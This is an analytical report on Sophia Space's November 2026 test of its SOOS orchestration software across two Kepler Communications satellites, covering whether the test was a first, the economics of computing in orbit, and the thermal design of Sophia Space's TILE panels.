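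Kepler, which sells computing in orbit, and Axiom would both have gained from announcing the first job to run across Kepler's satellites. Neither company announced one. This doesn't prove that no earlier job ran, but it makes Sophia Space's claim somewhat more likely to be true of Kepler's network.

SOOS is third-party software to Kepler, so Kepler's claim to support such software across satellites became much stronger in November. If the two satellites did form the first distributed computer in orbit, Kepler built the hardware and the network for it.

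### When the claim is true

DeMillo's claim is probably true in a narrow sense. No earlier report describes software that joined general-purpose processors on two satellites over a direct link and managed them as a single pool. Even this narrow claim is true only if SOOS could place a job on either satellite. If it ran a separate cluster on each, with nothing assigning work across both, the processors did not form a single pool, even though the satellites shared a network.

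The claim is false if a distributed computer only has to share one job between satellites, because Three-Body did that in February 2026. It is also false if a system only has to be capable of meeting the conditions, because Kepler advertised that capability in March. If satellites only have to exchange information and decide together what to do, Starling did that before any of the others.

A stricter definition would require an outside customer's application to have run across two satellites under a common scheduler. Nobody, including Sophia Space, has publicly reported doing this. The company has signed a paying customer for its service on Kepler's satellites, so it could still be the first.

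A few facts would settle most of the remaining doubt. Zhejiang Lab could say whether software or an engineer divided the work on 6 February. Kepler and Axiom could say whether they ran a job on two satellites before November, and Lockheed could say whether HiveStar ever split a calculation in orbit. Sophia Space could name one job that SOOS placed and explain how it chose the satellite. Until then, it would be safer to call the test the first publicly reported use of Kubernetes to join processors on two satellites over a laser link.

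| System | Several computers in orbit | Several satellites | Direct link | Managed as one pool | Outside applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iridium and Starlink | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Tiansuan with KubeEdge, 2021 | No, the rest were on the ground | No | No | Only with the ground | Possible by design |
| Starling, 2023–24 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Observations only | Selected experiments |
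| Pony Express 2, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Advertised | No |
| Three-Body, February 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | One shared job, no known pool | From partners, by July |
| Kepler's cluster, March 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Advertised | Advertised |
| Satlyt, October 2026 | No, three of four were simulated | No | No | In simulation | Simulated |
| SOOS, November 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Reported, without details | Not yet reported |

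## Which computing work is worth doing in orbit, and who pays for it

If SOOS did form the first distributed computer in orbit, it was a small one. Nvidia sells several versions of the Jetson Orin, and the fastest is almost 14 times as fast as the slowest. Kepler Communications did not name its version when it put the modules into service, so the computing power of the test could lie anywhere in a wide range. The table uses Nvidia's original ratings, in trillions of operations per second:

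| Version of the Jetson Orin | One module | Six modules, as in the test | All 40 modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orin Nano, 4 gigabytes (slowest) | 20 | 120 | 800 |
| Orin NX, 16 gigabytes | 100 | 600 | 4,000 |
| AGX Orin, 64 gigabytes (fastest) | 275 | 1,650 | 11,000 |

On the same measure, Nvidia rates the H100, a data-center GPU from 2022, at 3,958 trillion operations per second. Six of the fastest modules would have about 42% of one H100's computing power, and six of the slowest would have 3%. All 40 of Kepler's modules would equal fewer than three H100s, and a single server on the ground usually has eight. Nvidia's newer data-center GPUs are more than twice as fast as the H100.

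These are theoretical maximums. Nvidia counts calculations with 8-bit whole numbers and assumes half the numbers in the AI model are zeros, which the chip can skip. Without that assumption, the ratings of both the Jetson and the H100 fall by about half.

The American Bazaar called Kepler's cluster the largest in orbit. That is true only if Kepler chose one of the faster versions of the Jetson, because the first 12 satellites of China's Three-Body constellation can together perform 5,000 trillion operations per second. But ship-finding software doesn't need the largest cluster, since even a slow Jetson can search several image tiles a second.

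### Edge computing and orbital data centers

BetaKit's *Kepler Communications' space-based data centres come online* described Kepler's network as effectively a set of orbital data centers. Kepler calls it edge computing, and most engineers reserve "orbital data center" for much bigger facilities that would compete with data centers on Earth.

*Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026) adds a category between the two, computing on satellites that already exist to relay data. The relay company has already paid for the spacecraft, pointing system, laser links and ground stations, so revenue from computing has to cover only a small share of those costs. The SOOS test belongs in this category. Most of the uses Sophia Space proposes for the software are edge computing.

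Turyshev, a physicist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, calculated what it would take for a true orbital data center to compete on cost. In his example, the computers receive one megawatt, more than 400 times what Kepler's 40 modules could draw. The data center would need about 5,640 square meters of solar panels and 2,500 square meters of radiators to get rid of the heat. The whole spacecraft would weigh 34 to 59 kilograms per kilowatt of computing.

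On the ground, the building, power supply and cooling for a kilowatt of computing cost $10,000 to $40,000. The GPUs themselves don't enter the comparison, because either location needs them. At 40 kilograms per kilowatt, an orbital data center can match the ground only if building and launching a kilogram of spacecraft costs no more than:

- $10,000 ÷ 40 = $250, at the low end of ground costs
- $40,000 ÷ 40 = $1,000, at the high end

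SpaceX advertises a Falcon 9 launch at $74 million for up to 22,000 kilograms, or about $3,360 per kilogram. At that price, the launch costs 3.4 to 13.5 times the entire budget, not including the cost of building the satellite. Ground links, operations and early failures would reduce the budget further.

This doesn't rule out orbital data centers for good. SpaceX's own costs are lower than its prices, and a much cheaper rocket would change the result. But even with free launches, the satellites would have to cost less than $1,000 per kilogram to build, which only mass production is likely to achieve.

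Several companies are trying anyway. Google plans groups of solar-powered satellites carrying its AI chips, in a project called Suncatcher, and launched its test satellite in October. Starcloud, an American startup, wants to train AI models in space and launched a test satellite with one H100 in November 2025. On paper, that chip has more than twice the computing power of the six modules in the SOOS test combined. SpaceX has applied to the US Federal Communications Commission for a constellation of up to a million satellites for computing.

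Turyshev estimates that it would take 170,000 to 461,000 satellites of 100 kilowatts each to hold the growth in US data centers between 2023 and 2028. Experts cited by The American Bazaar don't expect large orbital data centers before the 2030s and think processing data collected in orbit will come first.

Sophia Space is interested in both markets. It offers edge computing now and describes this as a step toward entire constellations of its own. According to ServerNews, DeMillo argues that orbit is becoming more attractive because parts of the United States already restrict building data centers. That argument supports orbital data centers, but the Kepler test provides no evidence about their cost.

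### The case for edge computing

The argument for processing data in orbit has five premises:

1. Satellites collect more data than their operators can send down.
2. Processing makes the data much smaller and keeps what the customer needs.
3. The customer benefits from getting the result sooner.
4. The data can reach the processors.
5. The cost is acceptable.

The last two conditions must hold for every customer. The others can partly replace each other, since a customer may pay for speed without needing to save bandwidth, or the reverse.

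### How much data the links can carry

The first premise is true of most satellites today. For example, a satellite that sends data down at 50 megabits per second for ten minutes a day can deliver 3.75 gigabytes daily, and a good camera can produce that much in minutes.

Kepler weakens this premise because it also sells faster links. Its laser connection runs at 2.5 gigabits per second and, running continuously, could carry 27 terabytes a day, about 7,000 times as much. A customer that connects to Kepler's relay may no longer need Kepler's computers. Laser links straight to the ground are improving too. Turyshev cites a NASA demonstration in which a small satellite sent data down at 200 gigabits per second, enough for 7.5 terabytes in a five-minute pass.

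Everyday rates are lower than either figure because customers share Kepler's links and clouds block lasers between satellites and the ground. Turyshev therefore warns against judging a system by its peak rate. Sensors also improve, and an operator that gets ten times the bandwidth may launch a camera that produces ten times the data. The premise will probably remain true for the most demanding sensors, such as high-resolution radar, but become less true for ordinary cameras.

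### What gets lost when data shrinks

In *Which Workloads Belong in Orbit?*, Singh (2026) measured how far processing can shrink satellite images. Singh ran the two experiments on the ground with archived images, though the paper calls them "in-orbit" prototypes.

The first experiment used images of Seattle and Bengaluru from the European Sentinel-2 satellites. Singh chose ten clear, ten partly cloudy and ten very cloudy scenes of each city. A program replaced each image with the outlines of its clouds. This shrank each batch of ten scenes from about 31 megabytes to less than 0.1 megabyte, a reduction of 99.69% to 99.996%. At 50 megabits per second, sending a batch would take about a hundredth of a second instead of five seconds.

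That is impressive only if the customer wants to know where the clouds are. A cloud map helps decide which images to send down, but it contains no information about the ground. The experiment was also easier than real work in orbit would be, because the images came with the cloudy pixels already labeled, so Singh didn't have to run an AI model to find them.

In a second, more demanding experiment, Singh combined two images of Los Angeles, taken on different dates, to estimate the relative heights of buildings. The program selected 20,000 distinctive points in each image, found 6,517 matches between them, and kept 1,219 that fitted a single alignment. (The paper gives the share of matches kept as 0.62, but 1,219 out of 6,517 is 0.19.) The result took up 1.57 megabytes, 99.49% less than the original images' 306 megabytes.

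However, the program produced usable heights for only 11.45% of the pixels. Singh notes that working systems usually aim for more than 60% to 80%, and attributes the poor coverage partly to differences in lighting between the two dates. If the output grew in proportion to coverage, a result covering 70% of the pixels would be about 9.6 megabytes, and the reduction would fall to a factor of about 32.

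Ordinary compression shrinks such images by a factor of 5 to 20 and keeps the picture, so the real advantage of processing may be closer to a factor of two to six than 195. The only measured result from a satellite, the KubeEdge project's 90% cut, is also modest at a factor of ten.

A customer also has to know in advance what to look for. If a satellite sends down a list of ships and deletes the image, nobody can later search that image for an oil spill or check a disputed ship with a better model. One compromise is to send the list immediately and the compressed image later, when the link is idle. The customer still gets the list quickly, but this saves much less bandwidth.

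### How much time orbit saves

The value of fast results depends on what the customer is watching. A cargo ship moves about 10 meters in a second, while a missile at 15 times the speed of sound moves about 5 kilometers. Kepler wants to detect and track such missiles. Its chief executive, Mina Mitry, argues in *Kepler raises $615 million to build defence sensing network in orbit* (Ladurantaye, 2026) that the only credible way to do this is with real-time links and processors close to the sensors.

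Kepler's laser links probably matter more than the processors in orbit. Without a relay, a satellite might have to wait an hour or more for a ground station. Kepler's network eliminates almost all of that wait, even if all the computing is done on Earth. Sending Singh's 306 megabytes over Kepler's laser takes one second, so processing the images in orbit would then save at most that second, and a Jetson could easily cancel the saving by being slower than a GPU in a data center.

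Processors in orbit save much more time when a sensor produces data faster than the link can carry it. A sensor that generates 5 gigabits per second produces twice as much data as Kepler's current laser can carry. After ten minutes of observation, half the data is still waiting, and the last of it arrives ten minutes late, by which time a missile would have landed. A customer tracking missiles therefore needs to shrink the data before sending it.

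In *When to compute in space*, Thummala and Falco (2025) proposed a formula for deciding where to run a computing job. It scores each possible location from 0 to 1 on measures such as speed, energy, cost and reliability, then takes a weighted average. It subtracts points for missing information and excludes any location that breaks a fixed limit. They tried the formula on two jobs, using invented inputs.

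One job, detecting intruders in a satellite's computer systems, had a time limit of 250 milliseconds. A computer at a ground station was assumed to take 600 milliseconds and a data center on Earth 320, so both were too slow. An orbital data center scored 0.745 and the satellite's own computer 0.742.

This isn't evidence for orbital data centers. The gap is tiny, and the satellite's own computer led 0.806 to 0.801 before the deduction for missing information. Thummala and Falco list the same eight measures for both locations, so the deduction should have been the same for both and left the order unchanged. The delays they assume also wouldn't apply to Kepler's network. A signal from the farthest satellite in the ring could travel to the ground and back in about 140 milliseconds, leaving a data center on Earth time to answer within the limit.

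The other job, loosely modeled on Suncatcher, was training an AI model. A data center on the ground scored 0.784, satellites 0.675, and a combination of the two 0.352. The ground scored highest even though Thummala and Falco assumed that training would cost less in orbit, at $10 per unit of work against $12 on the ground. Different weights could change the order. The formula is most useful to engineers for finding which assumption decides the result.

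### Whether other companies' satellites can connect

Kepler's processors are of little use to an Earth-observation company if its satellites can't send them data. In April, according to ServerNews, Kepler handled data uploaded by users on Earth and data from equipment aboard its own satellites. It planned to connect other companies' satellites but had not yet done so.

Kepler has since begun to sell such connections. Kepler Communications' *US Brochure* (2026), from May, offers two-way laser links on demand for customers' "space assets". Kepler Communications' *Kepler Announces On-Orbit Compute Capacity on Optical Data Relay Network* describes how customers with computers on Kepler's satellites can book laser links to bring data in and send results out. When commercial service began in August, Kepler Communications' *Kepler Delivers Optical Infrastructure for Real-Time Space Operations* (2026)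 listed links that the company had proven, including links between satellites, to more than ten ground stations and to an aircraft, but it named no other company's satellite.

So far, the known sources of data for Kepler's processors are sensors on Kepler's own satellites and users on the ground. No one has publicly reported another company's satellite sending data to the processors.

The technology seems ready. General Atomics connected its own laser terminal on an aircraft to one of Kepler's earlier test satellites, so Kepler's equipment can work with another manufacturer's terminal. An aircraft in flight is arguably a harder target than a satellite, because it vibrates and the beam has to pass through the atmosphere. Kepler also leads work on how outside users will connect to HydRON, a laser network that the European Space Agency is developing, according to Military Aerospace's *Kepler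 leads HydRON user-terminal work for ESA optical network*. The Lithuanian company Astrolight will supply the terminal, and Kepler will supply the spacecraft.

A bigger problem is that customers' satellites need a compatible laser terminal, which nobody can add once a satellite is in orbit. Kepler therefore has to wait for its customers' next generation of satellites or carry their sensors on its own. It will carry optical sensors for NorthStar, a company that tracks objects in space, according to ExecutiveBiz's *NorthStar & Kepler Partner on Space-Based Sensor Deployment*. Those sensors will be a few meters from a Jetson, so their data won't need a laser link to reach it.

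For an operator designing a new satellite, it is simpler to put the processor next to the sensor. A Jetson costs at most a couple of thousand dollars, weighs little and needs no laser. The Canadian company MDA Space is doing something similar on its new radar satellite, which scans a strip up to 700 kilometers wide. The company plans to demonstrate onboard processing that finds ships in the radar signals and sends customers a report, without using Kepler's computers.

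Shared processors still have some advantages. They can combine data from several satellites, such as a radar image from one and a photograph from another. They can take over work when a satellite's own computer is too busy or short of power. A customer can also rent a newer processor on a relay satellite instead of launching a replacement. But these markets are narrower than the market for all satellites with too much data, and combining data requires several satellites with compatible lasers.

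### What it costs to add computers to a relay satellite

Kepler's satellites look very inefficient as data centers by Turyshev's measure, mass per kilowatt of computing. Each weighs about 300 kilograms, and its four modules together draw at most 240 watts. That is at least 1,250 kilograms per kilowatt, more than 20 times the upper end of his range for a purpose-built orbital data center.

But Kepler would have launched nearly all of that weight anyway to relay data. The modules, their wiring and their share of the cooling probably add only a few kilograms. For this reason, Turyshev considers computing on relay satellites one of the two most promising early uses, along with processing data from sensors in orbit. His condition is that the operator mustn't have to add lasers, ground stations or power for the computers.

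Kepler's modules also have far more bandwidth for each watt of computing than a large orbital data center would. Turyshev gives the example of a one-megawatt system that runs at half capacity and exchanges 10 gigabits per second with the ground. It can move about 9 gigabytes for each kilowatt-hour its computers use. One of Kepler's lasers, shared by four busy modules, could move about 4,700 gigabytes per kilowatt-hour. A large orbital data center would therefore have to concentrate on jobs that need a lot of calculation but little data transfer, such as simulations, while Kepler's small computers can take in large images.

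Orbital computing isn't cheap compared with computing on the ground, even though the extra cost is low. Suppose an H100 rents for $3 an hour in a data center on Earth. At the same price for the same computing power, six of the fastest Jetsons running nonstop would earn about $11,000 a year, and all 40 would earn about $73,000. Kepler has raised more than $650 million, so it clearly isn't planning to rely on revenue at ground prices.

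Customers therefore have to pay for where the computing is done. A shipping company won't care how many operations a second its money buys if a report arrives in time to reroute a vessel. It will compare the price of the report with what it would lose by waiting for a ground station, or with the price of images from a company whose satellites do their own processing.

### Mitry's argument for small processors

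Mitry defends the small size of Kepler's computers. He expects orbital computing to consist mostly of inference, so he wants many GPUs spread over many satellites. In a TechCrunch interview that ServerNews reported in April, he said that a chip that draws kilowatts but works only 10% of the time is unproductive, and that Kepler's GPUs are always in use.

Given his numbers, he is right. An H100 that runs 10% of the time averages 396 trillion operations per second. Two of the fastest Jetsons running constantly perform 550 trillion, and together they draw 120 watts at full load, compared with the H100's 700. The difference in power matters more in orbit than on the ground because a satellite needs enough solar panels, batteries and radiators for its busiest moments, even if it is idle most of the time.

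But the comparison changes both the size of the chip and how busy it is. If both chips received the same jobs, the one that is 14 times as fast would be idle more often. When both are fully busy, the H100 does about 20% more work per watt. Small processors are therefore the better choice when demand is low, which is a fair description of the market today. If demand grew enough to keep large chips busy, Mitry's argument would be much weaker.

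A processor that is always busy also makes customers wait. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, jobs arrive at random at a single processor, and their lengths vary at random too. If the processor is busy for a fraction *u* of the time, the average wait is *u* ÷ (1 − *u*) times the average length of a job. For jobs that take 10 seconds on average:

| Share of time the processor is busy | Average wait before a job starts |
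|---|---|
| 50% | 10 seconds |
| 90% | 90 seconds |
| 99% | 16.5 minutes |

At 100%, the queue grows without limit. Several processors sharing one queue would shorten the wait, but it would follow the same pattern. Long waits undermine the main reason for processing data in orbit, because a missile warning can't wait 16 minutes for a free GPU. Redundancy also requires idle capacity, such as the two processors that SOOS kept in reserve.

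Kubernetes lets an operator give urgent jobs a higher priority, so that they push less important ones off a processor. Kepler could fill idle GPU time with background work, such as sorting old images, and interrupt it when a warning comes in. The GPUs would then be busy almost all the time, and urgent customers would hardly wait. However, customers can do background work just as well on the ground, so they would pay only ground prices for it.

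Kepler has not published figures on how busy its processors are. Mitry made his claim one month after the modules went into service and four months before Kepler announced commercial operations. Kepler also had room for Sophia Space on two satellites, which carry eight modules, a fifth of the total. Kepler may have kept the modules busy with its own tests, but that wouldn't be evidence of demand from paying customers.

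### Sophia Space's proposed uses

The uses that Sophia Space lists for SOOS differ a lot in how well they suit a few small processors on relay satellites:

| Proposed use | Where the data comes from | How soon customers need results | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile warning | Infrared sensors in orbit | Seconds | False alarms are dangerous, and armed forces may insist on their own hardware |
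| Space domain awareness | Telescopes in orbit | Minutes | Few sensors in orbit so far |
| Maritime awareness | Radar and cameras in orbit | Minutes to hours | New radar satellites can find ships themselves |
| Disaster response | Cameras and heat sensors in orbit | Minutes to hours | Rescuers often want the image too |
| Weather | Many satellites and ground instruments | Hours, or minutes for storms | Forecasts need data from all over the world |
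| Spacecraft operations | The satellite's own readings | Seconds to days | Little data to shrink |
| Manufacturing | Equipment in orbit | Seconds | Hardly any factories in orbit |

Space domain awareness looks like the best fit for orbital computing for now. Kepler has a customer for it whose sensors will be on the same satellites as the processors, and a list of detected objects is much smaller than the images it comes from.

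Singh's paper includes a scoring system for such choices. It averages ratings from 1 to 5 on five criteria: how well the work tolerates delay, how much processing shrinks the data, how well the work tolerates faults, whether the data originates in space, and how much calculation is needed. Classifying radio signals received in orbit scores highest, at 4.4. Preparing satellite images scores 4.2, as does building 3D models from them. Running language models on batches of text scores 3.2, training them 3.0, and monitoring a satellite's health 2.6.

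The ranking is sensible for most satellites, but it penalizes urgent work. Missile warning would score at or near the bottom for delay, because Singh assumes that results often have to wait for a ground station. On a network with permanent laser links, urgency is a reason to use orbital processors. Singh's road map also puts laser links in the last of three stages, after powerful GPUs and cheap electricity. Kepler already has the lasers but is still short of power and computing capacity, so its customers can combine data from several satellites sooner than Singh expects, though only with small models.

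### Customers and prices

Sophia Space has extended its contract with Kepler to bring in paying customers, according to Mediasat. One customer has signed and a second is ready to start. Sophia won't name them or say what they want to run. DeMillo said the company charges for GPU use and access "the same way a data center would", but it hasn't published prices or said how many modules the extended contract includes.

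If the system still has six modules, there isn't much to sell, since two customers that each want three would fill it. Sophia Space also has to pay Kepler out of what it earns, and Kepler sells computing to customers directly. To justify its share, Sophia Space has to make the processors easier to use or more reliable than Kepler does. Profit may not be the aim yet, because a startup whose own hardware has never flown gains a lot from showing investors and future customers that somebody pays for its software.

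Governments are likely to be the most important customers, directly or through contractors. *Канадская Kepler Communications привлекла $430 млн на расширение спутниковой сети лазерной связи* (2026) reports that Kepler has more than 20 customers. About 30% of them are defense agencies and another 30% are civil space agencies, including NASA, ESA and the Canadian Space Agency. Kepler doesn't disclose its revenue, but defense agencies could account for much more than 30% of it, since military contracts tend to be large.

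Armed forces will pay for a few seconds of warning, and they care less than companies about the price of a GPU hour. They also have stricter requirements. A defense agency might refuse to run its software on a processor shared with commercial customers, or on a satellite that a foreign company controls. Mitry presents Kepler's Canadian ownership as an advantage because it offers allied governments an alternative to American suppliers.

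Kepler's new funding could solve the problem of getting data to the processors. Ladurantaye reports that Kepler will spend part of it on more computing power and on sensors that it will own or operate itself. Kepler would then have a steady stream of data without waiting for other companies to install lasers. Sophia Space would benefit if Kepler let SOOS customers use that data. But Kepler could instead process the data with its own software and sell the finished warnings, and then it would need the modules it now rents to Sophia Space.

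## How far the result carries over to Sophia Space's own hardware

Sophia Space will depend less on Kepler's modules once it can fly its own. In the November release, DeMillo described the SOOS test as the first of several steps, followed by dedicated computing hardware, then standalone satellites and finally constellations.

This roadmap relies on an inference: SOOS worked on Kepler's satellites, so it will work on TILEs. That follows only if four other things are true:

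1. A TILE has the same processors as a Kepler satellite.
2. SOOS can move from one to the other without major changes.
3. A TILE can power itself and get rid of its own heat.
4. Software that manages six processors can also manage thousands.

The November test provides good evidence for part of the second premise, none for the third, and very little for the fourth.

### The TILE and its patent

A TILE is a flat panel, one meter square and about a centimeter thick, according to Payload. Solar cells cover the side that faces the Sun. The processors sit behind them, pressed against a sheet that spreads their heat across an aluminum plate. The plate radiates the heat into space, a form of passive cooling that needs no pump. DeMillo says 92% of the power a TILE generates goes to computing, compared with 66% to 72% in systems that pump heat away.

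Sophia Space's design grew out of research at Caltech and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory on collecting solar power in orbit and beaming it to Earth. According to Pipeline, Alkalai's group decided to put computers on the panels and beam down data instead. Sophia Space and Caltech received a patent on the design on 14 July 2026, according to GeekWire. The published application, *Space-Based Data Centers* (2025), describes tiles divided into four "quads", typically three for processors and one for network switches and a battery, with a gap between the hot solar cells and the electronics. Patent examiners considered the design new, but they don't test whether the cooling works.

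The application assumes less usable power than DeMillo does. It assumes that a tile's solar cells supply 259 watts and that 80% of this, or 207 watts, is left after conversion to the voltages the processors need. DeMillo's figure of 92% would leave 238 watts, almost exactly what four of the largest Jetson Orins draw at full load. DeMillo may be leaving out conversion losses, or Sophia Space may have improved the design since it filed the application in 2024.

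Even 92% is only slightly better than the most efficient data centers on Earth, which already deliver about 90% of their electricity to the computers. The stronger argument for passive cooling is that Sophia Space doesn't have to launch pumps or worry about them breaking.

### The same chips, at least at first

Each Kepler satellite has four Jetson Orin modules, and so will the first TILEs. DeMillo called this a coincidence, according to Mediasat. Because of it, Sophia Space can reuse much of the low-level software, and what it learns about how the modules behave in orbit will still apply to the TILEs.

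ServerNews reports that later TILEs can also carry Qualcomm chips or processors from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. Kubernetes runs on many kinds of computer, so SOOS could probably manage any of these. Customers would have more trouble with the Qualcomm chips, because developers usually have to adapt AI programs written for Nvidia's GPUs before they run well on Qualcomm's.

Power also limits the choice of chip. A data-center Blackwell GPU draws about a kilowatt, roughly the output of four TILEs. Alkalai told GeekWire that the tiles exchange only data, over optical fiber, so one TILE can't draw electricity from its neighbors. Sophia Space would therefore have to choose a much smaller version of the chip.

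Identical chips may also age differently on a thin panel than inside a 300-kilogram satellite. DeMillo expects to replace TILE hardware about every six years, partly because of radiation damage, according to Aerospace America. The lower of the two measured limits for the Jetson Orin is 19,000 rad. A TILE that reached this limit in six years would receive about 3,200 rad a year, some 20 times Google's estimate for a well-shielded satellite in a similar orbit. Sophia Space has not published how much shielding a TILE will have.

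### How much of the software moves over

SOOS ran in a container on Kepler's satellites, where Kepler's software managed the hardware. On a TILE, SOOS has to work with batteries, heaters, temperature sensors and switches that Sophia Space chooses.

The parts of SOOS used in November, which copy the software to new processors and run containers on them, should need few changes. The parts that control a TILE's hardware have never run in orbit, and they need more testing because a mistake in them can do more damage. A bad update to a TILE's battery control software could cause the loss of the TILE, whereas a bad container update on Kepler's satellite might lose a customer's job.

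### The heat balance

A panel in orbit can get rid of heat only by radiating it. The power it radiates is εσAT⁴, where A is the radiating area and T is the temperature in kelvins. The emissivity, ε, measures how well the surface radiates compared with a perfect radiator, and σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square meter per kelvin to the fourth power.

Sunlight near Earth delivers about 1,361 watts per square meter. Suppose a TILE absorbs 90% of that, or 1,225 watts, and has an emissivity of 0.9. All of this power eventually becomes heat, including the electricity, because the processors turn it into heat as they work. If the whole panel is at one temperature, it settles where the outgoing power equals the incoming:

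- If both faces radiate, T⁴ = 1,225 ÷ (2 × 0.9 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸), so T is 331 kelvins, or 58°C.
- If only the back radiates, T is 394 kelvins, or about 120°C.

Nvidia allows the mounting plate of the AGX Orin, the largest version, to reach about 80°C. The first panel is 22°C below that limit and the second is 40°C above it. A TILE therefore needs to radiate heat from its sunlit side too, although most descriptions mention only the dark side. In the patent application's example, the solar cells turn 259 of the 1,225 watts into electricity, and the other 966 watts would leave mainly through the front.

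The gap behind the solar cells keeps most of their heat away from the processors. With perfect insulation, the front radiates only the cells' waste heat and the back only the processors' heat:

| Design | Front | Back |
|---|---|---|
| No insulation, both faces radiate | 58°C | 58°C |
| Perfect insulation, 259 watts of electricity | 98°C | −6°C |
| Perfect insulation, 400 watts of electricity | 83°C | 24°C |

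The 98°C agrees well with the application's estimate that the cells will reach about 100°C or more. Sophia Space plans a one-megawatt array of 2,500 TILEs, so each TILE would have to generate 400 watts.

These figures leave out heat from the Earth, sunlight the Earth reflects, heat that leaks through the insulation and hot spots around the processors. They are for a panel that faces the Sun squarely and has been in sunlight long enough for its temperature to settle.

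*Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (Gaalema, Indyk and Staley, 2026) presents a similar calculation that includes the Earth's heat. In it, a well-insulated panel generating 368 watts per square meter reaches 84°C to 88°C at the front and 17°C to 24°C at the back, depending on the orbit. At an altitude of 600 kilometers, close to Kepler's, the Earth adds about 34 watts to each face. This would warm the uninsulated panel from 58°C to about 62°C, still well within the limit.

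Their preferred design uses cheaper solar cells that have to stay cooler, so it deliberately lets 80 watts per square meter leak to the back. The back then reaches 35°C and the chips about 41°C, far below the usual 105°C limit inside a GPU. Gaalema and colleagues estimate that a chip near 105°C uses about a third more energy for each fragment of text it generates than one near 40°C.

The best outside support for the idea behind TILE is a calculation by Gaalema and colleagues for a different panel. Their design spreads heat with a vapor chamber, a thin sealed box in which water evaporates near the chips and condenses elsewhere. They expect the chips to be only 5°C to 7°C hotter than the radiator. They have not built a panel, and they list detailed thermal simulation and radiation testing as future work.

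DeMillo describes a heat spreader pressed against an aluminum alloy, and the patent application suggests a special graphite. The choice of material matters a lot for a 60-watt Jetson in the middle of a quad 50 centimeters across. If the spreader were a one-millimeter sheet of good graphite, the area around the module would be roughly 8°C hotter than the quad's edges. With ordinary aluminum of the same thickness, it would be about 60°C hotter. Graphite would leave a comfortable margin, but aluminum alone could overheat the module even if the panel's average temperature was fine.

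A TILE could also run short of power outside the favorable orbit that these calculations assume. In an ordinary low orbit, a satellite spends about 35 minutes of each circuit in the Earth's shadow. The patent application allows for 100 watt-hours of storage, enough for an average of about 170 watts over that time, so four Jetsons under heavy load would have to slow down. If a TILE is mounted on an arm beside a customer's satellite, the satellite may also block part of its view of space, which would make it harder to cool.

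The physics is sound, and passive cooling of a TILE will probably work. The remaining problem is an engineering one, and Sophia Space can test it in a vacuum chamber before the first flight.

### What SOOS could not practice on Kepler's satellites

The main function Sophia Space could not test on Kepler's satellites is moving work to spread heat across TILEs. Since TILEs don't share heat or power, moving jobs is the only way to even out their temperatures. By the simple heat balance, taking a 60-watt job off a busy, well-insulated TILE would eventually cool its back by 10°C to 15°C. SOOS could move a job to another module on a Kepler satellite, but the heat would stay in the same spacecraft and Kepler's equipment would still have to remove it.

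Cold is also a problem. If a perfectly insulated TILE stopped computing, its back would receive only the Earth's heat and fall toward −110°C, while its front rose to about 120°C. Real insulation leaks heat, so the back would stay much warmer, and a TILE has heating for its batteries and memory. But SOOS may still have to give idle TILEs some work to keep them warm. Data-center operators sometimes do the opposite, packing jobs onto a few machines and switching off the rest to save power.

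The run on Kepler's satellites also could not test whether SOOS can ration a TILE's battery, route data around a broken quad or update the firmware of Sophia Space's own hardware.

The first TILE flight will fill some of these gaps. Sophia Space (2026) announced in June that the TILE would fly in 2027 on a Nova, a standard satellite body made by the American company Apex. Via Satellite's *Sophia Space Raises $7M, Selects Apex Space Bus for Orbital Compute Demo* (2026) reported that undisclosed customers will run tests during the flight. According to Payload, the TILE will process data from the satellite's sensors, and engineers will try AI models on it for tasks such as image processing.

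Alkalai described the flight to GeekWire as a demonstration of "a tile with four GPUs". If only one TILE flies, SOOS can move work among the TILE's four quads but not to another TILE, so SOOS's ability to balance heat across an array would stay untested until a later mission. Sophia Space planned to build two TILEs with the money it raised in February, and flying both would make the mission much more informative.

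### From six processors to 10,000

The largest product Sophia Space plans is an array of about 2,500 TILEs. With four processors per TILE, the array would have about 10,000, compared with the six that ran SOOS in November. Coordinating distant satellites gets harder as the network grows, but the TILEs in one array would be close together. If they formed a square, it would be 50 meters on a side, so messages between them would take well under a millisecond.

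The number of processors causes other problems. The Kubernetes project designs its software for clusters of up to 5,000 nodes, so SOOS would have to divide the array into several clusters or use fewer, larger nodes. At the earlier estimate of one radiation crash per module every 12 years, six modules would have one crash every two years, while 10,000 would have more than two a day. SOOS also kept a quarter of the processors in reserve in November. Doing the same in an array of 10,000 would leave 2,500 idle, so Sophia Space would want a different rule.

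Copying would have to work differently too. If the first copy of SOOS installed all the others one at a time, at a minute each, filling the array would take almost a week. If every new copy also made copies, the number could double each minute and reach 10,000 in under 15 minutes, provided the network could carry the traffic. The public accounts don't make clear which method SOOS used in November.

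Power may also fall short of the one-megawatt target. At the patent application's 259 watts per tile, 2,500 TILEs would generate about 650 kilowatts. With the efficient cells that Gaalema and colleagues assume, they would generate 920 kilowatts, which is close enough to the target. The application describes a one-megawatt module as a square 60 meters on a side, equal to 3,600 TILEs.

DeMillo says that the 2,500-TILE array should fold up inside a Falcon 9. SpaceX says the rocket can carry at most 22,800 kilograms to low Earth orbit, so each TILE could weigh up to about 9.1 kilograms, including its share of the thrusters and the rest of the spacecraft. That seems achievable, since Gaalema and colleagues estimate only about 3 kilograms per square meter for their panels, though those use custom parts. The array would then have to unfold and stay flat. Testing software on Kepler's satellites can't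 reduce the risk of twisting, which Gaalema and colleagues call the most urgent structural risk for their own, far longer array of 2.2 kilometers.

### Changing dates

Sophia Space ran SOOS in orbit in 2026, as it had promised in February. The dates for its hardware have moved around more:

| Step | Dates given earlier | Most recent date |
|---|---|---|
| First TILE in orbit | Late 2027 or early 2028 (Payload, February) | 2027 (Mediasat, November) |
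| TILEs on sale | 2027 (Aerospace America) | 2028 (Mediasat, November) |
| First constellation | Four to six satellites in 2029–2030 (GeekWire, July) | Ten satellites, launching from 2028 (September) |
| Orbital data centers | By the 2030s (Payload, February); by 2030 (Via Satellite, June) | Early 2030s (Knobbe Martens, after the July patent) |

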